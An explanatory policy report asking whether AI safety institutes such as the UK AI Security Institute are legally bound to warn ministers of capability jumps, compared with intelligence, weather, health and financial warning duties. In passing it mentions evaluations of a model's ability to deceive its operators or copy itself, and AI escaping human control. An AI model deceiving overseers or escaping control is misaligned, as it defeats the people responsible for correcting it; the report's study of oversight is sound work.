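# Do government AI safety institutes have a mandate or duty to warn?

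## What AI safety institutes do and what a duty to warn is

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada each run one. In the European Union the nearest counterpart is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Staff at these bodies often see powerful models before the public does, so they may be the first officials to notice that AI is about to become much more capable. They might tell a minister even if the law doesn't oblige them to.

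A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. New releases constantly push older models out of this group, which has no precise boundary. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged disagreement over the term and settled on "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI". It also included specialised systems with a high potential for harm in the new institute's scope.

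An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the model's public release. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets, or try to persuade it to help with a weapon after it refuses. The department's plans covered misuse of this kind, social harms such as manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The evaluations have no pass mark, and the department wrote that the institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

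Governments began founding these bodies in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced the UK's institute on 2 November, just after an international summit on AI safety. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", and her department gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances. Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading firms, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also need secret national security knowledge that only a state has. The United States and Singapore set up similar bodies. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, from the Center for AI Safety, presented all three as answers to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer while it is new,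 when nobody knows enough about its effects to steer it well.

### Research bodies, standards bodies and regulators

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research body within the government's science department. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests models that companies choose to share with it. AISI describes its purpose as informing governments so that they can keep the public safe. It can find that a model is dangerous, but it has no authority to keep it off the market.

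A standards body sets out methods of measurement and good practice, which others usually adopt voluntarily. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement agency. In autumn 2026 the centre was renamed to include "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. CAISI also evaluates models, which makes it partly a research body. Its budget is about an eighth of AISI's.

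A regulator makes or enforces binding rules. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, contrasts the center with the American car safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards. The AI Office is a regulator in this sense. Britain has several regulators that handle AI within their own fields, including the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, whose joint work the Institute for Government describes in *Artificial intelligence*.

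A duty to warn matters more for a research institute than for a regulator. A regulator that finds a defective car can order a remedy itself, but a research institute that finds a dangerous model can only tell the company, a minister or the public. If it has no duty to do so, there are few other safeguards. One argument against such a duty is that AISI's access to unreleased models depends on companies' cooperation, and a company might share less if it knew that every alarming result would go straight to a minister.

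### Duty, power, task and habit

Four different arrangements can put a warning on a minister's desk, and only one of them is a duty to warn.

A duty to warn is a binding requirement to warn a specified recipient about a danger once a stated condition is met. For example, under US Intelligence Community Directive 191 (ICD 191), an intelligence agency that learns of an impending attempt to kill someone must warn the intended victim or that person's protectors, and cannot decline simply because it has other priorities.

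A power to warn is legal permission to issue a formal warning, with no requirement to use it. For example, most American states have laws that permit, and in some cases require, therapists to disclose a threat of death or serious injury, according to Coverys, a medical liability insurer. A therapist who stays silent does not break a law that only permits disclosure, but most state courts have separately recognised a duty to protect foreseeable victims. In AI law, the EU's scientific panel has a power to warn.

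A general task of informing government is looser still. AISI lists "informing policymakers across the UK and allied governments about emerging capabilities and risks" among its activities. An annual report or a weekly phone call could satisfy that. The wording does not specify any event after which staff must inform policymakers, so nobody could identify when the institute had failed to do so.

Institutes also brief ministers out of habit, which requires no written rule. Two former US officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that CAISI's officials had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. News of a worrying test result could travel very fast by either route, perhaps faster than under a statute. But a change of personnel could close either route without anyone amending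 a law or breaching a duty.

An institute can keep ministers well briefed without having a duty to warn them, so its briefings are not evidence of such a duty.

### Six questions, with ICD 191 as the worked example

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, issued ICD 191 in July 2015. It covers violence against people, not AI, but it is a useful example because its operative sentence contains the words "duty to warn". The same six questions apply to any institute.

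1. Is there a binding text? A speech, a web page or a mission statement does not bind. Nor does a bill: when a House committee approved a measure in June 2026 to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), CAISI's legal position stayed as it was. ICD 191 does bind the agencies, but their own director imposed it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015), found no statute or court precedent that compelled it and concluded that the agencies seemed to have taken it on voluntarily. Congress added a statutory layer in December 2025. Under the US Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), an agency head whose agency warns an American inside the United States must also notify the director of the FBI, who must set up a system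 for recording such notices. That obligation begins only once the agency has decided that it owes a warning and has given one. The decision itself still rests on the directive, which a later director could replace.

2. Does it say "must" or "may"? ICD 191 uses "shall", the lawyer's "must". The exceptions need reading just as closely. An agency may waive the warning if giving it would unduly endanger US personnel, intelligence sources or operations, if the victim already knows of the threat, or if there is reason to believe that the victim is, for example, a terrorist or a drug trafficker. A "must" with broad waivers can work much like a "may". As a check, the directive provides for review by senior officers and for a justification when an agency decides not to warn, steps that appear in the records requests attached to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amended Complaint* (2019).

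3. What triggers the warning? Under ICD 191 it is "credible and specific information" about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. The harms are few and familiar. An analyst may doubt whether a report is credible but will rarely wonder what counts as a kidnapping.

4. Who receives it? The recipient is the intended victim, American or foreign, or whoever is responsible for protecting that person. An AI safety institute would be warning upwards, to a minister, and a sister directive is closer to that shape: ODNI's *ICD 190* requires agencies to identify and report "critical information". (ODNI is the office of the Director of National Intelligence.) A phrase such as "policymakers" names no recipient, because no particular official can complain of having heard nothing.

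5. By when? An agency must warn "in a timely manner while protecting sources and methods", in the words of the directive that the US District Court for the District of Columbia quoted in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2020). That sets no number of hours, and it lets secrecy compete with speed. The 2025 statute is stricter about the notice to the FBI, which has to go out "immediately".

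6. What must the recipient do next? The duty in ICD 191 falls on the agency alone, and the person it warns may ignore the message. In March 2024 US officials invoked the duty to warn Russia of an attack two weeks before gunmen struck a concert hall outside Moscow, as Newsday (2024) reported. Three days before the attack President Putin dismissed such Western warnings as provocations. At least 139 people died. A public alert from the US embassy had spoken of the next 48 hours, according to DW, and the attackers came 15 days later, so anyone inclined to doubt the warning had a missed date to point to. The Americans had done what their directive required. A minister who gets a warning about AI could likewise file it and do nothing, unless the text demands a reply or a decision.

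Even with good answers to all six questions, the public could not see whether an agency complied. Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018, and press reports indicated that US agencies had earlier intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, and the Committee to Protect Journalists asked for the records of any warning. The directive requires agencies to document the "method, means, and substance of any warning given", as the federal appeals court noted in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA* (2021), so records should exist if an agency took any step under it. The agencies refused to confirm or deny having such records. A State Department spokesperson had said publicly that the United States had no advance knowledge of Khashoggi's disappearance, but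 the district court held that one agency could not waive another's right to secrecy. The appeals court upheld the refusal in August 2021, according to the Knight Institute. Outsiders cannot tell from the case whether the duty to warn Khashoggi ever arose, or whether an agency waived it or failed to carry it out. The same could happen with an AI safety institute, because much of what it learns is commercially confidential or classified.

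### Why a capability jump makes a poor trigger

The third of the six questions is the hardest to answer for AI. A government would want to hear about a capability jump, which is a rise in what AI can do that is large or fast enough to change the risks the government must prepare for. Weather services and health authorities work under their own warning rules, whose triggers have advantages that a capability jump lacks.

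AI has no agreed unit of danger, and even the methods for measuring one part of it are unsettled. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", roughly the extra help an AI system gives a person attempting a task. Weather forecasters, by contrast, measure wind in shared units, can usually watch a storm approach, and can check afterwards whether it came. Health officials facing a known disease have laboratory tests and case counts. A new disease is harder to assess, and is probably the closer comparison to AI.

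Tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do. Completing a dangerous task shows that the model is capable of it, but failing shows only that the testers' own prompts and tools did not get it to succeed. The UK science department called this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" in 2023. Because of it, an institute could miss a jump in capability and still comply fully with a duty to report what it finds. If better tools later reveal the ability in an old model, it is unclear when the jump happened and when a reporting deadline should start.

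AI threats are also hard to detect in advance. ICD 191 refers to an "impending" threat, and a murder plot has a target and usually some preparation that an agency can detect. By contrast, the department warned that AI capabilities linked to loss of control "may emerge unexpectedly". It did suggest watching for the use of AI systems to create more powerful ones, since that could bring rapid advances. This may be the closest thing the field has to an advance sign of danger, but it would show only that faster progress was likely, not which dangers would result.

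Even with perfect measurements of the model, evaluators would still have to judge how much the results matter. The importance of a new hacking ability depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards hold and how quickly defenders can repair their systems. Two competent evaluators could therefore agree on every score but disagree about whether the government's risks had changed.

If the trigger for a duty to warn is "a significant increase in capability", cautious staff will report every major release and ministers will stop reading the reports, while staff who dislike raising false alarms can always say that the increase was not yet significant. A numerical threshold on a named test is easier to enforce, but it becomes useless once every new model passes it, and it misses any danger that the test's designers did not foresee. ICD 191 avoids much of this trouble by naming a few harms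 and leaving officers to judge only whether the information is credible and specific. The equivalent for AI would be a short list of dangerous abilities, with the duty starting on the day an evaluator first sees a model display one. Ministers would then learn of a jump in capability only after it had shown up in a test, which may be later than they would like.

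## Warning duties in weather, health and financial law

Governments already require some experts to warn of danger. Japan's weather agency must warn of floods, governments must report unusual outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), and the Bank of England must tell the Treasury when a failing bank may need public money. All of these duties rest on binding texts, so the answer to the first of the six questions is the same for each. The answers to the other five differ widely, and laws that look strict are often loose about what triggers a warning or when it is due.

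### Weather: a duty at each link of the chain

Article 13 of Japan's *Meteorological Service Act* (1952), in the English text from Japanese Law Translation, provides that the Japan Meteorological Agency "must give suitable forecasts and warnings for general use". The duty covers weather, earthquake shaking, tsunamis, storm surges, high waves and floods. For other water hazards, the article's next paragraph uses "may" instead of "must", giving the agency a power to warn but not a duty.

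The word "suitable" gives forecasters wide discretion, but Article 13-2 removes most of it for the worst events. The agency must set criteria in advance, such as amounts of rain, after consulting prefectural governors, who must in turn consult their mayors. It must then publish the criteria. When its predictions meet them, it must issue an emergency warning, and anyone with the data can check afterwards whether it did.

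The Act also binds those who receive the warning. When the agency issues an ordinary warning, it must immediately notify the police, the fire agency, the coast guard, the prefectures, two telephone companies and the public broadcaster NHK, among others. NHK must broadcast it immediately. The prefectures only have to "make efforts" to tell the mayors, and the mayors to "make efforts" to tell residents. For an emergency warning, however, prefectures must notify mayors immediately, and mayors must immediately take steps to inform the public.

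The level of the alert determines what municipalities do next. A five-level system was due to start on 28 May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Switch to Revamped Weather Warning System* (2026). At Level 4, a new "danger warning" prompts municipalities to instruct residents to evacuate, so mayors don't have to work out what the warning means. At Level 5, when a disaster may already have begun, municipalities order people to take emergency action.

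Article 11-2 of the same Act is closer to the situation of an AI safety institute. It requires the agency's Director-General to report immediately to the Prime Minister after finding a risk of a large earthquake affecting certain designated areas, and to report again whenever circumstances change. The recipient, the required action and the deadline are clear, but the trigger is a problem. The provision dates from a period when Japanese seismologists hoped to detect a great earthquake in the Tokai region, on the Pacific coast, shortly before it struck. In 2017 a government panel concluded that no established method could predict one with the certainty this required, and by then no Director-General had ever made the report.

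Article 23 forbids anyone but the agency to issue warnings of these hazards, except in cases the Cabinet allows. The public therefore doesn't have to choose between conflicting warnings, but if the agency misses a hazard, almost nobody else may lawfully warn the public.

American law is much less detailed. Under 15 U.S.C. 313 (Justia, *Duties of Secretary of Commerce*, 2024), the Secretary of Commerce "shall have charge of" weather forecasting and "the issue of storm warnings", along with frost signals and rainfall reports for the cotton trade. The Secretary delegated this work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the parent of the National Weather Service, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The section requires the Secretary to take charge of warnings but doesn't specify what triggers a particular warning, who must receive it or when it must be issued, so in the terms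 used so far it sets a general task.

The National Weather Service issues warnings routinely despite its loose remit. Its hazards are visible, the public expects to hear about them, and the news media report it when the service misses a tornado. An AI safety institute faces none of these pressures, since it can keep a worrying test result to itself. The American arrangement is therefore weak evidence that a loose remit would be enough for AI.

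### Health: the Annex 2 test

The International Health Regulations bind every WHO member state that has not opted out (Resolve to Save Lives, *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States*, 2026). Each state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's term for an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. The current text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

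States decide what to notify with a flow chart in Annex 2. A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For other events of potential international concern, including those of unknown cause, officials work through four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
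4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. The questions set no numerical thresholds, but non-binding examples help officials answer them. For instance, infections among health staff suggest a serious impact, and a patient's recent foreign travel suggests a risk of spread. If officials don't yet know enough to answer the questions, under Article 8 the state "should" keep WHO advised and consult it. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should".

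The outbreak in Wuhan shows how the test works. On 31 December 2019 the city's health commission announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia, seven of them severe, and gave no cause. The annex treats an event as serious if it could have a high impact, even when very few people have fallen ill, so seven severe cases out of 27 would justify a yes to question 1. The answer to question 2 is more clearly yes, because the annex lists an unknown agent among its first examples of an unusual event. Two yeses meant that China had to notify WHO. Officials didn't need to identify the virus first or establish whether it spread between people.

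The 24-hour deadline gives states more time than it suggests, because it runs from the state's own assessment, which can start late. Annex 1 requires states to develop the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government could take three days from the time a report reaches national level and still claim to have met the deadline. During negotiations on the latest amendments, several countries, including Russia, India and the United States, proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessment to the notification article itself (WHO, 2023). The article that states adopted in 2024 contains no such limit.

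China's conduct in the first days is harder to judge than its critics sometimes suggest. WHO's office in China found the Wuhan announcement on the commission's website, and WHO asked the government for verification on 1 January 2020. Officials sent figures on 3 January, which was late because Article 10 requires a reply within 24 hours with whatever information is available. They could argue that they still notified WHO on time, because national experts had reached Wuhan on 31 December and the three days for assessment and notification ended on 3 January. But a Wuhan doctor had reported the strange cases to local health officials on 27 December, a week before WHO heard from Beijing.

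China's later withholding of information is harder to defend. After a notification, a state must keep sending WHO timely and detailed information, including laboratory results where possible. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 3 January, but the first genome was not made public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published one without waiting for official permission. Chinese officials confirmed only on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

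Reporting also failed at the local level. The Regulations require states to build a local capacity to report essential information immediately, but on 3 January Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for warning colleagues in a private chat group four days earlier. The duty to notify fell on the Chinese state and did not protect the doctors whose reports the state depended on.

WHO, which received the notification, did not act quickly either. Its Director-General must determine whether a notified event is an international emergency, after hearing from the state concerned and a committee of outside experts. The committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at the request of its member states, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak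 had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting. The Director-General has no overall deadline for deciding, so a delay can still follow a prompt notification.

States have since amended Annex 2, the easiest part of the law to fix, to name clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause among the events that officials must put through the test. The old wording already covered such clusters, though, so officials in Wuhan did not lack a category for the outbreak.

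National practice can add a step that the treaty text does not mention. When a British laboratory confirms a case of a listed disease, the UK's contact point seeks sign-off from the health department before notifying WHO, according to the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. The protocol keeps the 24-hour limit, so the sign-off must happen within that time.

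The EU runs its own alert system alongside WHO's. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/2371, national authorities or the European Commission must post an alert when a threat meets three conditions. First, it must be unusual for the time and place, dangerous to life or health, fast-growing, or too much for national capacity. Second, it must affect more than one member state. Third, it must require a response at EU level. For each condition, it is enough that the threat may meet it, so authorities needn't wait for the harm to happen. After an alert, member states must consult each other on their response if the Commission or one of them asks.

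The regulation's article on alerts sets no deadline in hours. According to *Alert notifications in the EWRS*, rules made under the EU's previous health-threats law required an alert within 24 hours of when a state or the Commission "first became aware of the threat", and missing information was no reason for delay. A deadline that runs from awareness is much harder for officials to extend than one that runs from the end of their own assessment.

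### Finance: warning the people who pay

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system. The President of the European Central Bank chairs it, and the governors of national central banks hold most of the votes. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the board "shall provide warnings" when it identifies significant risks to financial stability, but the board itself decides which risks are significant. Issuing a warning requires a simple majority, and making it public requires two-thirds of the votes cast. The board can address warnings to the European Central Bank or to national authorities, so some members may be voting on warnings to their own institutions.

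The board can also issue a recommendation, which takes a two-thirds majority and must include a timetable. Recipients must report what they have done and "substantiate any inaction", a rule usually called "act or explain". If the board finds the explanation inadequate, it tells the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, but it cannot impose a fine. The rule applies only to recommendations. The recipient of a warning alone need not respond, so anyone who borrows "act or explain" for a duty to warn would have to extend it to warnings.

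The closest match to a duty on an AI safety institute to alert a minister is section 58 of Britain's *Financial Services Act 2012*. Under it, the Bank of England "must immediately notify the Treasury" if it thinks there is a material risk of any of three situations: ministers might reasonably be expected to want to rescue a financial institution, the authorities might use their special powers over failing banks at a cost to the Treasury, or the deposit compensation scheme might ask for government money. The Bank must give or confirm the notification in writing, and must tell the Treasury if the situation changes substantially or the risk passes.

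The trigger depends on a decision that the recipient may soon have to make, not on a capital ratio or sum of money. Parliament left the detail to a published memorandum between the Bank and the Treasury, which must cover what counts as a "material risk". HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on resolution planning and financial crisis management* (2017) starts from the risk stages that supervisors already assign to each firm, but does not use them as a "formulaic test". The amount of public money at stake makes no difference. In borderline cases, "the Bank will tend towards notification." The Treasury can also raise a concern itself and ask the Bank whether it calls for a notification.

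The default is justified because the Bank has a motive to protect its independence by delaying a notification. Once it has given one, the Chancellor may direct it to take certain steps if they are necessary to deal with a serious threat to financial stability. The Treasury must normally show Parliament any direction it gives, but these sections contain no such rule for notifications, so the public may never learn that the Bank gave one.

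In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council brings the main financial regulators together under the Treasury Secretary. One of its purposes is to respond to "emerging threats" to stability, according to the U.S. Code's *Council authority*. It must report to Congress and testify on such threats every year, and each voting member must sign a statement on whether enough is being done, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, Banks and Banking*. The signature is useful because members who think too little is being done can't hide that view without signing a false statement. But the report follows a yearly schedule, so a threat that emerges in January could go unreported for most of the year unless the council chooses to speak sooner.

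The council's advice doesn't bind anyone either. The GAO, Congress's audit office, argued in *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) that non-binding recommendations are a poor fit for a body whose mission is to respond to systemic problems.

The council has also changed what it considers a threat without any change in the law. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in December 2025 that the statute does not define financial stability and that the council would give more weight to economic growth and security. Council minutes from the same month (FSOC, 2025) describe a "pro-growth agenda" and a new working group on AI. In testimony two months later, Bessent (2026) complained that earlier annual reports had described nearly every major market as a vulnerability. He told senators that the new format was "tuning out the white noise". He may be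 right that a report is no use as a warning if it flags everything. Still, what the council has a duty to report depends on what its current chair considers a threat.

The table puts the remaining five questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Must or may | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Recipient's next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, emergency weather warning | Must | Published criteria | The public, through prefectures, mayors and NHK | Officials notified immediately after issue | Pass it on |
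| Japan, earthquake report | Must | Director-General finds a risk | Prime Minister | Immediately | Not set in this Act |
| US, storm warnings | Must "have charge" | None | None | None | None |
| WHO members, outbreaks | Must | Listed disease, or two yeses out of four | WHO | 24 hours after assessment | Decide whether it is an emergency |
| EU, health alerts | Must | Three conditions together | Commission and other member states | None in the alert article | Consult, if asked |
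| EU, systemic risk warnings | Must, once the board finds a significant risk | Board's judgement | Whomever the board addresses | None | None; "act or explain" for recommendations |
| UK, risk to public funds | Must | Material risk that ministers will need to spend | Treasury | Immediately | Decide on any use of public money |
| US, financial stability | Must report | The calendar | Congress | Yearly | None |

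The two American arrangements are not strictly duties to warn, because neither has a condition that triggers a particular warning. The European Systemic Risk Board's duty is a borderline case, because it begins only after the board's own members have agreed that the risk is significant.

### L'Aquila and the fear of being wrong

In Italy, a court convicted experts over a reassurance given before an earthquake. Small tremors had shaken the city of L'Aquila for months when members of a national risk commission met there on 31 March 2009. In a television interview before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, said that the tremors posed no danger because they were releasing energy. Seismologists reject that reasoning. An earthquake on 6 April killed more than 300 people, and relatives said that some victims had stayed indoors because of the official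 reassurance, although local custom was to sleep outside after a tremor.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had argued that the seven assessed the risk carelessly and misled the public. Many scientists abroad protested that Italy was punishing seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake, which the prosecutors had not alleged. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that outcome a year later.

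The experts spent more than two years under investigation and on trial, and two more under a conviction, before their acquittal. Others in their position might start warning about everything, so that nobody can accuse them of false reassurance, or they might stop giving public advice. A legal duty with heavy personal penalties would push AI evaluators in the same directions. The acquittals suggest a more useful response, which is to keep a written record of what the experts concluded, separate from what an official tells the public, so that others can see who made a mistake.

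### What could carry over to AI

Much of this law would work for AI without any way of measuring AI danger. Legislation could name a minister for an institute to warn, as the Bank of England warns the Treasury, and require the institute to send updates when its view changes. It could also require the minister to reply with reasons. The old EU rule that missing information does not justify delay would suit AI well, because evaluators almost never have complete information. Lawmakers could also copy WHO's power to take up reports from other sources and demand an answer within 24 hours. An institute could use this power when it hears of an incident at a company that has not reported it.

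A duty to warn can also allow for confidentiality. Unless WHO and the reporting state agree otherwise, WHO must keep the state's report from other governments until the event becomes an international emergency or meets another listed condition, such as confirmed international spread. This reduces the risk to a state of reporting early. A similar promise might reassure AI developers who fear that an institute's warning will expose their trade secrets, but a promise that lasted too long would leave the public uninformed.

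The trigger in section 58 may be the most useful part for AI safety institutes to borrow. Evaluators often can't say how dangerous a model is, but they may be able to say that ministers could soon face a decision, such as whether to order urgent repairs to hospital computer systems. The Bank's duty works on roughly that basis and favours notification in doubtful cases. The comparison is limited because the Bank also supervises the firms and holds plans for their failure, so it knows much more about them than an institute that depends on voluntary access knows about AI companies.

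Annex 2 would transfer only partly to AI. Its questions require judgement but no unit for measuring danger, so evaluators could answer similar ones about an AI model. But judging whether something is "unusual or unexpected" requires knowing what is usual. Epidemiologists have years of case counts for a given place and season. AI evaluators would have to write down what they expect from the next generation of models before testing it, or almost any result could look unsurprising in hindsight. Annex 2 also lists diseases that states must report after a single case. That list works because a laboratory can confirm a disease such as smallpox, but no comparable test can confirm that a model can help an amateur build a weapon.

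Japan's emergency criteria are the hardest for an AI safety institute to copy. They are based on rain gauge readings and long records of how much rain causes landslides, and forecasters can adjust the criteria if they produce too many false alarms. An AI safety institute would have few cases to learn from, and if a warning led a company to fix its model or delay its release, the institute couldn't find out whether it had been right.

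## The remit of the UK AI Security Institute

No statute governs AISI, whereas British law obliges the Bank of England to warn the Treasury. Ministers set out AISI's remit in a policy paper in November 2023. They have since changed it through written statements, web pages and a reorganisation of government departments.

### The founding paper

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* is a command paper, a document in which ministers formally present a policy to Parliament. Parliament doesn't vote on command papers, and they have no legal force. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used this one to turn an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into the institute on the day of publication.

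The department gave the institute three initial functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and exchanging information with policymakers, companies, other countries, academics and the public. A duty to warn would fit under the third function, but the department wrote that the institute would set up channels for sharing information "on a voluntary basis".

Several phrases in the paper come close to making warning part of the institute's job. The mission of minimising surprise comes closest, because a government can avoid surprise only if somebody tells it what is coming. But the department planned to pursue that mission by "developing the sociotechnical infrastructure needed to understand the risks", which means building tools, methods and expertise, and the institute could do all of that without alerting a minister.

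The words "early warning system" also appear. The department expected progress in evaluations to help officials and companies make better decisions, and to alert them early to "some of the most concerning risks". This is a prediction about what better tests will make possible, and it doesn't oblige anyone to pass a warning on.

The institute was to work with other teams, such as the department's new Central AI Risk Function, to "feed up to date information" about frontier AI into government. The stated aim was to keep regulation fit for purpose. The named recipient was a team of officials, not a minister, and the department set no deadline and did not specify any findings that staff had to pass on. It also promised that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with audiences ranging from policymakers to the public, which leaves the institute to judge what to share and when.

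The department said the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". This limits its power over companies, but it doesn't rule out a duty to warn. The European Systemic Risk Board also cannot fine anyone, but it has to issue warnings.

### A directorate without a statute

In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department and moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. AISI's home page still describes it as a directorate of the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move in a single sentence, along with the transfer of AI strategy and the use of AI in public services.

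A directorate is a division of a department and has no legal existence of its own. Its staff act on behalf of ministers, who can move it, merge it, close it or rewrite its purpose without asking Parliament. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute gave its mission as developing "an empirical understanding of frontier AI safety". The government's AI Security Institute page now gives it as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The current wording does name governments as the audience, but it no longer includes the aim of minimising surprise or the reference to "rapid and unexpected advances". Ministers changed the institute's name just as easily, informing Parliament through a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

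AISI also has no power to make companies show it their models. In 2023 the department had only a pledge from leading companies to give the Taskforce priority access, and it wrote that it would "seek" the same for the institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access still depends on goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. It reports that the White House asked AI companies in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days. During that time, a duty to warn ministers would have been of little use for any new American model AISI had not yet seen.

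Parliament has little means of checking how often AISI is unable to access a model. A Commons committee asked the government to report which models this had happened with, and why. Ministers replied that many details of AISI's work with developers were commercially sensitive and could not be published, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

### The promise of a statute

On 26 July 2024 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the newly elected Labour government, announced a law on the most powerful AI models that would "place the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing". His statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), promised a "permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI over the longer term" and said a consultation would follow "shortly".

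That November, Kyle described a more ambitious bill. It would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, Tech Monitor reported. Ministers fund and oversee such bodies but don't run them day to day. Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the change would give the institute "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to remarks reposted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The government was by then drafting the bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

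In January 2025 the government wrote that it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) gives this commitment a delivery date of spring 2025, but the same entry covers AISI's funding and the promised consultation, so it is unclear which was due by then. In its reply to the Commons committee, the government gave a more modest reason for the statute, to strengthen AISI's role in "leading voluntary collaboration" with developers. This fits poorly with Kyle's plan to make the testing agreements binding. On 3 February, ministers were still promising binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", in a statement republished by the parliamentary tracking website Parallel Parliament (2025).

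After that, ministers stopped repeating the promise when MPs and peers asked about it. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", and didn't mention AISI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Three months later a peer asked about giving AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra praised its research and repeated the point about existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, listed 37 bills but didn't mention further regulation of AI, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*,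 called the lack of a standalone AI bill a notable omission.

The government's position has since shifted a little. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The measures announced that day centre on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). Ministers will consider using the bill and related rules to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported, and to protect services such as hospitals from AI that escapes human control. New reporting rules could give the government useful information, but they would not by themselves oblige AISI to tell a minister what it finds in a test.

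As of early December 2026, AISI has no statute and the government has not announced a date for one. Ministers don't seem to have formally withdrawn the promise. Even if they kept it, AISI might have no duty to warn, because none of these statements mentions one. A "permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI" would be harder to abolish than the present remit but just as vague about what AISI must tell ministers.

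### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes a great deal, though no law requires it to. Its largest public survey of AI progress, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems and covers hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that the report's purpose is transparency and public understanding, and that it will inform policy decisions. According to the factsheet, AISI's test results also feed into daily work with AI companies, national security partners and other countries.

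A report that covers two years at once is a poor way to warn people, but it sets the expectations needed to tell whether a new result is surprising. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had beaten the earlier trend. This finding is close to a measured capability jump, and AISI published it although no rule required it to.

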